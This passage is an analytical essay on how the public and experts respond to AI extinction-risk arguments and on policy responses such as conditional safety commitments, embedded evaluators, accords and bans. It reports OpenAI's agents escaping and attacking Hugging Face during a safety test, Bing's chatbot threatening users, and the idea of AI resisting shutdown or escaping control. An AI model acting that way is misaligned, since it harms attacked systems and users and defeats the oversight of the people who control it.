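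In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people a packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that tests could make it safe. The data on society were about 147,000 times as probable if the packet had changed people's views as if it hadn't. For safety testing, the ratio was 37. The researchers included the packet to check that reading could change views within one session. Their main experiment tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes how people see it, and the wording made little or no difference.

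The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the view most relevant to extinction. Participants answered different questions about control before and after reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so differences between the questions could have hidden or exaggerated a change. The questions about testing had the same problem. Hou and colleagues analysed only the change within this group, although another 718 people read neutral articles about AI and could have served as a comparison.

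AI experts seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each one of four readings. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large effect. One expert objected that a text extended a line on a graph into the future, and said anyone who could do that reliably would be rich from the stock market.

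### News coverage and lasting effects

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of these risks, tested how real news items affected people's estimates of the probability of extinction. It divided 350 Americans into groups of 50, and each group read or watched one of seven items. Average estimates rose after every item, by between 4 and 11 percentage points. The largest rise followed a Time article in which Yudkowsky argued for shutting AI development down. One of the two smallest followed another Time article, co-written by the Observatory's director.

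The Observatory also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. After an item from The Economist, 52% gave AI more prominence than before, compared with about 30% after the items from Fox News. The Observatory thinks people respond more to sources they trust. That may be right, but the groups were small and there was no control group. People who have just read that AI could cause extinction are also likely to remember it when asked for examples, whether or not they believe it. An earlier study by the Observatory, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, found that awareness rose among Americans and Dutch people, but the share who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not increase.

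Asking people to list three events is more informative when they haven't just read an article. The table shows the share of Americans who named AI unprompted, as reported in Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

| Survey | Named AI among three possible causes of extinction |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
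| After the summer of 2026 | 34% |

The latest survey had only 300 participants, all from a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the Existential Risk Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. The increase is more informative because the question stayed the same. It suggests that years of news have made more people connect AI with extinction, though the surveys don't show how much of the increase came from the warnings rather than from improvements in AI or incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

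None of the studies that showed people a talk or a text questioned them again weeks later, so these studies can't show whether the effects last. Research on other subjects suggests that some persuasion lasts. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% compared with a control group, and the effect was just as large two months later. But the model responded to each person's own reasons, which an article can't do.

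### Whether people learn anything

Few of these studies measured what people had learned, and people can change their minds without becoming better informed. Hou and colleagues gave their readers a comprehension test, and 97 of the 100 people who read about catastrophic risks got at least seven of nine questions right. People can evidently follow this material, but judging whether an article's claims are true is harder than understanding them.

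AI Impacts found some evidence that people are bad at judging how compelling an argument is. One of the eleven arguments it tested was a dummy, which claimed that AI might threaten humanity by contributing a lot to music production. The dummy ranked third-lowest at raising people's estimates of the risk, but third-highest when people rated how compelling the arguments were. Some participants may have rated it highly because they agreed that AI will produce music, without considering whether that threatens humanity.

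Greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater knowledge. At Harvard, people with little familiarity with the subject became more confident in their estimates by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest increase of any group. They had heard a skilled advocate argue one side, followed by selected objections. They may well have understood the subject better afterwards, but the survey didn't test this. Some of their new estimates were near 0% and others near 100%, so they can't all have been good.

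Field measured how much people who build AI knew about safety research and found large gaps. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that nearly any aim gives an AI system reason to avoid being switched off. People who knew the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research.

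The correlation of −0.23 only weakly supports that inference, because familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the sample included safety researchers who know the term from their work. The adversarial collaboration between concerned experts and sceptics showed that people can know each other's arguments well and still disagree.

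### How people think about extinction

Some psychologists have studied how people judge extinction itself, rather than the evidence about AI. In an influential set of experiments published in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They wanted to learn whether people see a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and extinction.

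Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and extinction would end all of humanity's future. Most people disagreed. In one experiment only about 23% thought the step from 80% to everyone was the worse one. The share changed when Schubert and colleagues changed the scenario:

| Version of the scenario | Share who considered the step to extinction worse |
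|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% |
| The researchers ask people to consider long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity would otherwise have had a very good future | 77% |

People in the basic version were apparently thinking mainly about the deaths. When nobody died, or when the victims were animals, they paid more attention to the loss of the species. The usual answer in the basic version, that the first step is worse, is right if only the living count, because the first step kills 6.4 billion of the 8 billion people alive and the second kills the other 1.6 billion. Campaigners may therefore gain little by insisting that AI could kill everyone instead of most people, unless they also talk about the future that would be lost.

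In later work with 2,147 people in the United States and China, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people want society to spend far more on preventing extinction but see it as one important issue among several. The typical American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be around 30% before society should make prevention its top priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change these priorities. This may help explain why most voters who think AI could end humanity don't rank it among their top issues.

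CFG's explanation, that reminders of death make people defensive, is less well supported. It comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who think about dying cling more tightly to their existing beliefs. The paper admits that it has no direct experimental evidence of this happening with AI. In 2022, a group of 21 laboratories also reported failing to reproduce one of the theory's best-known experiments.

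People have mobilised against the threat of extinction before. Large movements opposed nuclear weapons, and CFG credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with influencing opinion and policy. But it argues that this danger wasn't abstract, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of other cities. If that is right, people can respond to a threat of extinction when they have seen something like it on a smaller scale.

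### Messages meant to produce action

A paper from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, includes a direct comparison of messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans read 18 statements about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four statements at random, and the person chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give all of them high marks.

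Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest results. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The paper's summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Most of mental health's poor result came from one unpopular statement, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, so a theme's average can depend heavily on the particular wording.

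The study concludes that concrete harms mobilise people better than extinction does, but its data support only the narrower claim that people say so when they have to choose. The method only ranks themes, so even the lowest-ranked theme could move many people to act, or the highest-ranked very few. Nobody in the study signed a petition, for example. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore lead to less action than its score suggests.

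CFG, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State also have an interest in the subject, since they wrote the paper to find out how to mobilise the public for AI regulation. Seismic had already argued for a focus on everyday concerns. But the groups take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

They also cite Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but they stayed rare. The Bletchley summit hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" rose sharply only in August 2025, amid news about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches at least record what people do, though a worried person might type "will AI kill us" instead of "AI extinction".

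The hope is that anger about present harms will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as compulsory testing, independent audits and liability for damage. But politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots, and a campaign about jobs could end in schemes to retrain workers, which have no effect on misalignment.

More recent tests suggest that warnings of catastrophe can persuade people if they start from a real event. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, covers focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about each part of a script. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as reasons to fear a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents had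 escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script too, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood and dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber. Its client also clearly had a side, since Engagious was looking for the best case for safety rules. But the result agrees with AI Impacts' finding that appeals to experts work badly.

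Whether or not they feared a catastrophe, participants in the first round had supported six proposed policies, including government tests, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. If this pattern holds more widely, a politician who wants these measures may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. Some conservative men worried that American rules wouldn't bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

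There is little evidence that any of this leads to action. People who read Johanna's frightening or hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

### What citizens decide after deliberating

A mini-public gives people more time with the arguments than they would usually spend reading an article alone, and has them talk to one another. Organisers choose citizens at random, adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population, and arrange for participants to hear evidence and question experts. In a citizens' assembly, which may last for days or months, participants also agree on recommendations. A deliberative poll is usually shorter, and instead asks participants the same questions before and after they deliberate.

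*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. In 2025 the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in the region. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery selected the 40 members. Over two weekends in November, they heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues from eight groups of concerns, and agreed on 20 proposals.

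The members proposed a federal office for AI, money for research, labels for human-made work, help for people who lose their jobs and a task force against cybercrime. None of the proposals was about extinction. In their preamble, they called AI a good servant and a bad master, and asked for limits on its ability to make decisions by itself. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI afterwards than before.

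The assembly does not show that informed citizens dismiss the danger. In the earlier survey, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly dealt with AI in general. The published account of its talks covers history, energy, data, regulation and digital sovereignty but does not mention the case for extinction risk, so members apparently did not hear it. The main expert was a professor from the centre that organised the assembly, though members rated the organisers highly for neutrality.

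Other public deliberations have also focused on questions other than extinction. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about things like jobs and housing. The lab compared them with 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans who didn't deliberate. The same design could be used to test whether deliberation changes views about extinction, but this study was about ordinary software. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, mentions two forums on generative AI that Meta ran in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as whether chatbots should be open with users and how long companies should keep data.

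The Collective Intelligence Project came closer to the subject by asking people to prioritize AI risks. CIP (2023) reports that participants wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and wanted to avoid relying too much on technology that nobody understands. This agrees with what Engagious found three years later, when people also wanted somebody to be in charge, whether or not they had a particular catastrophe in mind.

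Deliberation can have lasting effects. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and health care. About a year later, James Fishkin and colleagues found significant differences between the participants' votes and those of a control group. Politicians sometimes act on the results of deliberation. In Ireland, 64% of a citizens' assembly wanted abortion to be available for any reason, and 66% of voters agreed to repeal the constitutional ban in 2018. But the 150 members of France's climate convention later gave their government 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their 149 proposals into account.

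In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed an assembly on the question that Amodei had raised. She wants it to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly could say how much risk people would accept in return for the benefits, which no expert can decide for them. Its members would have to hear the strongest arguments on both sides of whether AI is dangerous, and each side's replies to the other, because the views of AI Impacts' participants moved in opposite directions depending on whether they saw counterarguments. Because the assembly would be independent of national governments, none of them would be obliged to carry out its decision.

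## Acting in ways that can be revised

Most proposals for dealing with AI risk fall between waiting for proof and permanently banning superintelligence. Their supporters want to reduce the danger, or at least learn more about it, through measures that people can drop or tighten as the evidence changes. But this flexibility also makes the measures easy to abandon, and AI companies have already weakened some of their earliest safety promises.

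### Laws that produce evidence

Keeping a choice open is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Governments can affect how much people learn. In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues argued in the journal Science that policymakers shouldn't just wait for better evidence about AI, because they can pass laws that produce it. The group included Narayanan, who has doubts about estimates of extinction risk.

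The group wanted governments to encourage testing before release, both by developers and by outside bodies. It wanted testers to state how much time and access they had, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish bad results. It said companies should describe their safety practices to the public as well as to officials, since journalists and academics are often the first to find harm. It also wanted governments to monitor harm after release. Nobody had settled which companies must report an incident, what counts as an incident, or who should be told. The group suggested learning from the American system for reporting cyberattacks.

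Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a legal "safe harbor" for outside researchers who follow agreed rules and responsibly report what they find, as American law already offers in cybersecurity. To find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, a researcher may have to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. This usually breaks the company's terms of service, so the researcher risks a ban or a lawsuit.

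People can support these measures without believing in extinction risk. But rules that apply only when a company releases a model can come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test, so the test itself was dangerous. Monitoring after release is good at finding fraud or bias, but it could reveal an extinction risk only if there were a warning shot first.

### When asking for evidence becomes a way to delay

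Five months before the Science article, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a demand for evidence can become a means of delay. They were criticising a 2024 essay by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted strong evidence of a risk before governments adopted policies that committed them heavily. Casper and colleagues thought the essay's recommendations were too vague to act on, and complained that five of its authors hadn't disclosed their ties to companies.

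Casper and colleagues compare demands for more evidence before acting with arguments that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to make. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print these remarks beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's AI safety bill, and invite readers to guess which is which.

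The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to misuse, but people also make it honestly and are sometimes right. Casper and colleagues chose tobacco and fossil fuels knowing how those disputes had ended. The evidence against smoking in 1965 was also much stronger than the evidence for AI causing extinction is now.

Their more useful argument is about which laws can wait. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may justify delaying a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label now.

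Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, such as registering the largest models, documenting how to shut them down, and protecting whistleblowers. Most of them require companies to put information in writing. Companies otherwise have a reason to avoid doing so. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later be used against the company in court. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report explaining why. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of the 15 measures, China nine, and the United States one. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own disclosure laws.

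The Science article adopted much of this position. It cites the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as having exploited uncertainty, and it lists its authors' company ties. The two groups now largely agree on what governments should do first. But Casper and colleagues worry too little about the burden on companies. Registering a model is cheap, but an outside risk assessment may not be, especially for a small company. Governments will also learn little from the documents unless they employ people who can understand them.

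### Promises that depend on evidence

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if specific evidence appears. AI companies usually call these if-then commitments. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction, then its developer will tighten security, restrict the model's use and monitor it continuously.

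These promises can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. A sceptic who expects the evidence never to appear gives up little by agreeing, while someone who fears catastrophe gets a response prepared in advance. The long halt to development considered earlier was worthwhile only if the risk was above 1 in 80. The next table shows how this threshold changes if governments halt development only after AI fails a test. It uses the invented tests from the discussion of passing and failing, and assumes that a later halt works as well as an immediate one.

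| When development halts | Dangerous cases halted | Safe cases halted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100% | 100% | 1 in 80 |
| After AI fails a fairly good test | 50% | 1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| After AI fails a test that dangerous models usually recognise | 10% | 1% | 1 in 800 |
| After AI fails a contrived test that trips up safe models | 50% | 30% | 1 in 130 |

Even a poor test makes the halt easier to justify, because people avoid most of the losses from halting if AI is safe. But the tests miss at least half of the dangerous cases. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 10% should still prefer to halt immediately. If governments keep the promise only half the time, the break-even probability stays the same, but the promise saves half as many lives.

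Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. For biological and chemical weapons, it worked roughly like this:

1. **Capability.** Anthropic named something a future model might do, such as helping people with modest resources and expertise to make a weapon.
2. **Test.** Staff measured what the model knew and whether it gave people real help.
3. **Trigger.** If the model crossed the threshold, stricter safeguards became compulsory.
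4. **Measure.** The safeguards included filters on what users asked and what the model answered, and better protection against theft of the model.
5. **Check.** The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the company had met its own terms. The board received their reports, and outsiders reviewed about once a year whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

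Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025, so the promise had some effect. OpenAI also acted on a threshold in 2026. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that the company temporarily slowed its work in August after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

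### How the promises fail

Tests of a model's risk are often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

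The triggers can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most policies left pausing optional, with phrases such as "may consider". The median score for measures against loss of control, the danger most relevant to extinction, was 6%.

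These scores rate written policies, and a company may behave better than its policy requires. But outsiders can't rely on a promise they can't check. Some promises also depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that such a rule didn't apply to them.

Companies can also rewrite their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places between February and August 2025. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The next version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to a substantial increase over "historical rates".

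The best-documented revision is Anthropic's. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that less careful companies would take the lead if it stopped alone, and that it couldn't achieve some of the planned safeguards by itself. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable governments was not yet possible. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the later ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

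Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than most people thought, because a clause in an earlier version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They add that the company had a perverse incentive not to admit it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force an expensive pause. This incentive grows stronger as the promised measure becomes more drastic, and it is hard to resist when the company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold.

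Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think honesty was better than a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. Their judgement of the company is reasonable, but it counts against conditional commitments, because the pause was meant for exactly the situation in which stopping would be expensive. They also note that a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously better than a critical report would.

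The revision also changed a threshold for AI research, from AI that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic to AI that can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup is close to the new threshold, and the baselines may differ, so reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic was just below it or already past it.

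AI companies name the evidence that would trigger their promises better than Du Pont did, but like Du Pont, they mostly judge that evidence themselves. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments verify and enforce the companies' commitments. California has made a start by fining companies that break their own published policies, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic hopes for a stock market valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

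### Preparing to absorb harm

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand and recover from harm than restrict AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they argue that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. They think the best defences are often outside the AI system. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

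The great advantage of resilience is that people don't need to predict which danger will come. Secure software helps against both human criminals and AI agents, and hospitals that can work without their computers are useful after any cyberattack. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* makes a similar case to governments, which usually rank threats by likelihood and prepare for the top ones. It recommends instead building abilities that would help in many kinds of crisis, and notes that Britain has begun to assess what its government could do in an emergency as well as what might go wrong.

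Resilience is worth building even if the risk of extinction is negligible. But recovery requires survivors who are still in control. If 99 of every 100 possible AI disasters were recoverable, a country that could recover from all 99 would still face the same risk of extinction. Experience with the smaller disasters might even make it overconfident.

Some resilience measures also work as prevention. An AI system trying to escape would find it harder to take over well-protected computers, and good fraud detection might catch one that needed human helpers. These defenses would slow a system of roughly human ability, but nobody knows whether they would stop a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a superintelligence is unlikely to appear suddenly and that people will find ways to control AI as it improves. Resilience may be enough if they are right, but otherwise it has to be combined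 with measures that stop the catastrophe from starting.

Publishing a model for anyone to download reduces the power of a few large companies and helps outsiders study the model. But nobody can recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous, whereas a company that has held a model back can publish it later.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is to slow AI development without stopping it. His plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order:

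1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each leading company with much the same access as employees. They check how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors in their offices in the same way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they let AI improve unchecked. They would need government help with some of this, partly because of antitrust law.
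3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying. Sharma reports that this might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The evaluators come first because companies won't slow down unless they can tell whether their rivals are slowing down too. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and to use it to make models safer. He calls existing models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research, whereas the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much.

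By the earlier calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if a year of extra research would cut that risk by about a twelfth. Amodei doesn't estimate how much the extra research would lower the risk, and his plan would achieve little if companies slowed down without doing more research.

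In November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. He still rejected a pause. He wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this commitment has no test or trigger.

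TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei assumes without argument that good management and moderate caution can make the risk very small. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, slowing down slightly would only postpone the catastrophe.

### The accord, the compact and the ban

President Trump refused to slow AI development, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding", with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work.

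On paper, the accord would fill gaps. When Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' policies, seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver clearly had a board committee to oversee risk. But Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document names no common auditor or testing method. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. The companies are to fix problems and decide for themselves when they have done so. According to Basu, the New York Times revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have heard those warnings, but the accord doesn't require it to act on them.

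The accord says that turning its terms into law later may make sense. Amodei called the accord only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility.

Britain has proposed an international version. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham said humans must always keep control of AI. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the countries that matter most, but needing their consent may make it vague. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee had requested in September. The compact could therefore delay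 binding rules in Britain.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, the bill would take away many of AI's present benefits as well as future ones. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wanted to limit recursive self-improvement that month. Both would have to define it, because AI already does part of the research at the leading companies.

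The table compares these measures.

| Measure | Cost | How easily people can reverse it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and protection for testers | Low | Easily, though published facts stay public | That better evidence would be useful |
| Conditional commitments | Low until the trigger | Too easily, if the company can rewrite them | That tests can detect danger |
| Resilience | Moderate, but useful against other dangers | Easily | That society could recover |
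| Embedded evaluators | Low | Easily | That companies can't be trusted to judge themselves |
| White House accord | Low | Very easily, because it is voluntary | That companies will police themselves |
| Manchester Compact | Low so far | Easily | That governments can agree on principles |
| Coordinated slowdown | High | Companies can speed up again but may not regain a lost lead | That the risk is substantial and more time would reduce it |
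| Sanders and Casar's bill | Very high | Congress could repeal it, perhaps slowly | That the risk is high and a ban would greatly reduce it |

Inexpensive measures need the least evidence to justify them, but most of them only reveal a danger, and someone must still be willing to act on the findings.

### Competition with China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and reduce their speed by half while Chinese companies carry on as before. The Chinese companies catch up after a year. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress at their old speed, which gives them six extra months for safety work. Stopping completely would gain them the same six months, just sooner. However they arrange the delay, they can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind.

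Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a longer lead or an agreement with China, and he wants both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models. These might lengthen the lead, but they make an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto, China's leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a modest start that needs little trust.

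Competition is a much weaker objection to disclosure, embedded evaluators or protection for testers, because these hardly slow a company down. By Casper and colleagues' count, China had also adopted far more of the 15 measures than the United States had, including model registration. And if the danger is loss of control, developing advanced AI first does not protect a country from it.

### Rules that outlive their reason

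People also worry that temporary rules will become permanent. Amodei himself gives the example of drugs, which typically take seven or eight years to get through American and European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most new drugs won't work and may be unsafe. If AI makes drugs much more reliable, the same rules could delay cures needlessly. AI rules could become outdated even faster. Many laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but a later model may be dangerous below that threshold or safe above it.

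Casper and colleagues consider a related objection, that rules about documents will lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the documents persuaded legislators of the need, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. They are right that the information a law produces is no reason to fear it, but a regulator may also want to keep its staff and powers after the evidence no longer justifies them.

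Governments sometimes relax rules, as American officials did with recombinant DNA and the EU did with high-risk AI. Voluntary promises have been too easy to drop. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years and never came into force.

One remedy is an expiry date, which makes legislators renew a law if they still want it. But a useful law could then lapse because Congress was busy or deadlocked, or companies lobbied against renewal. It would be safer to make the duty to test permanent and have the regulator review the details, such as the computing threshold, every year. Bommasani and colleagues similarly want any law that sets such thresholds to state how officials will update them.
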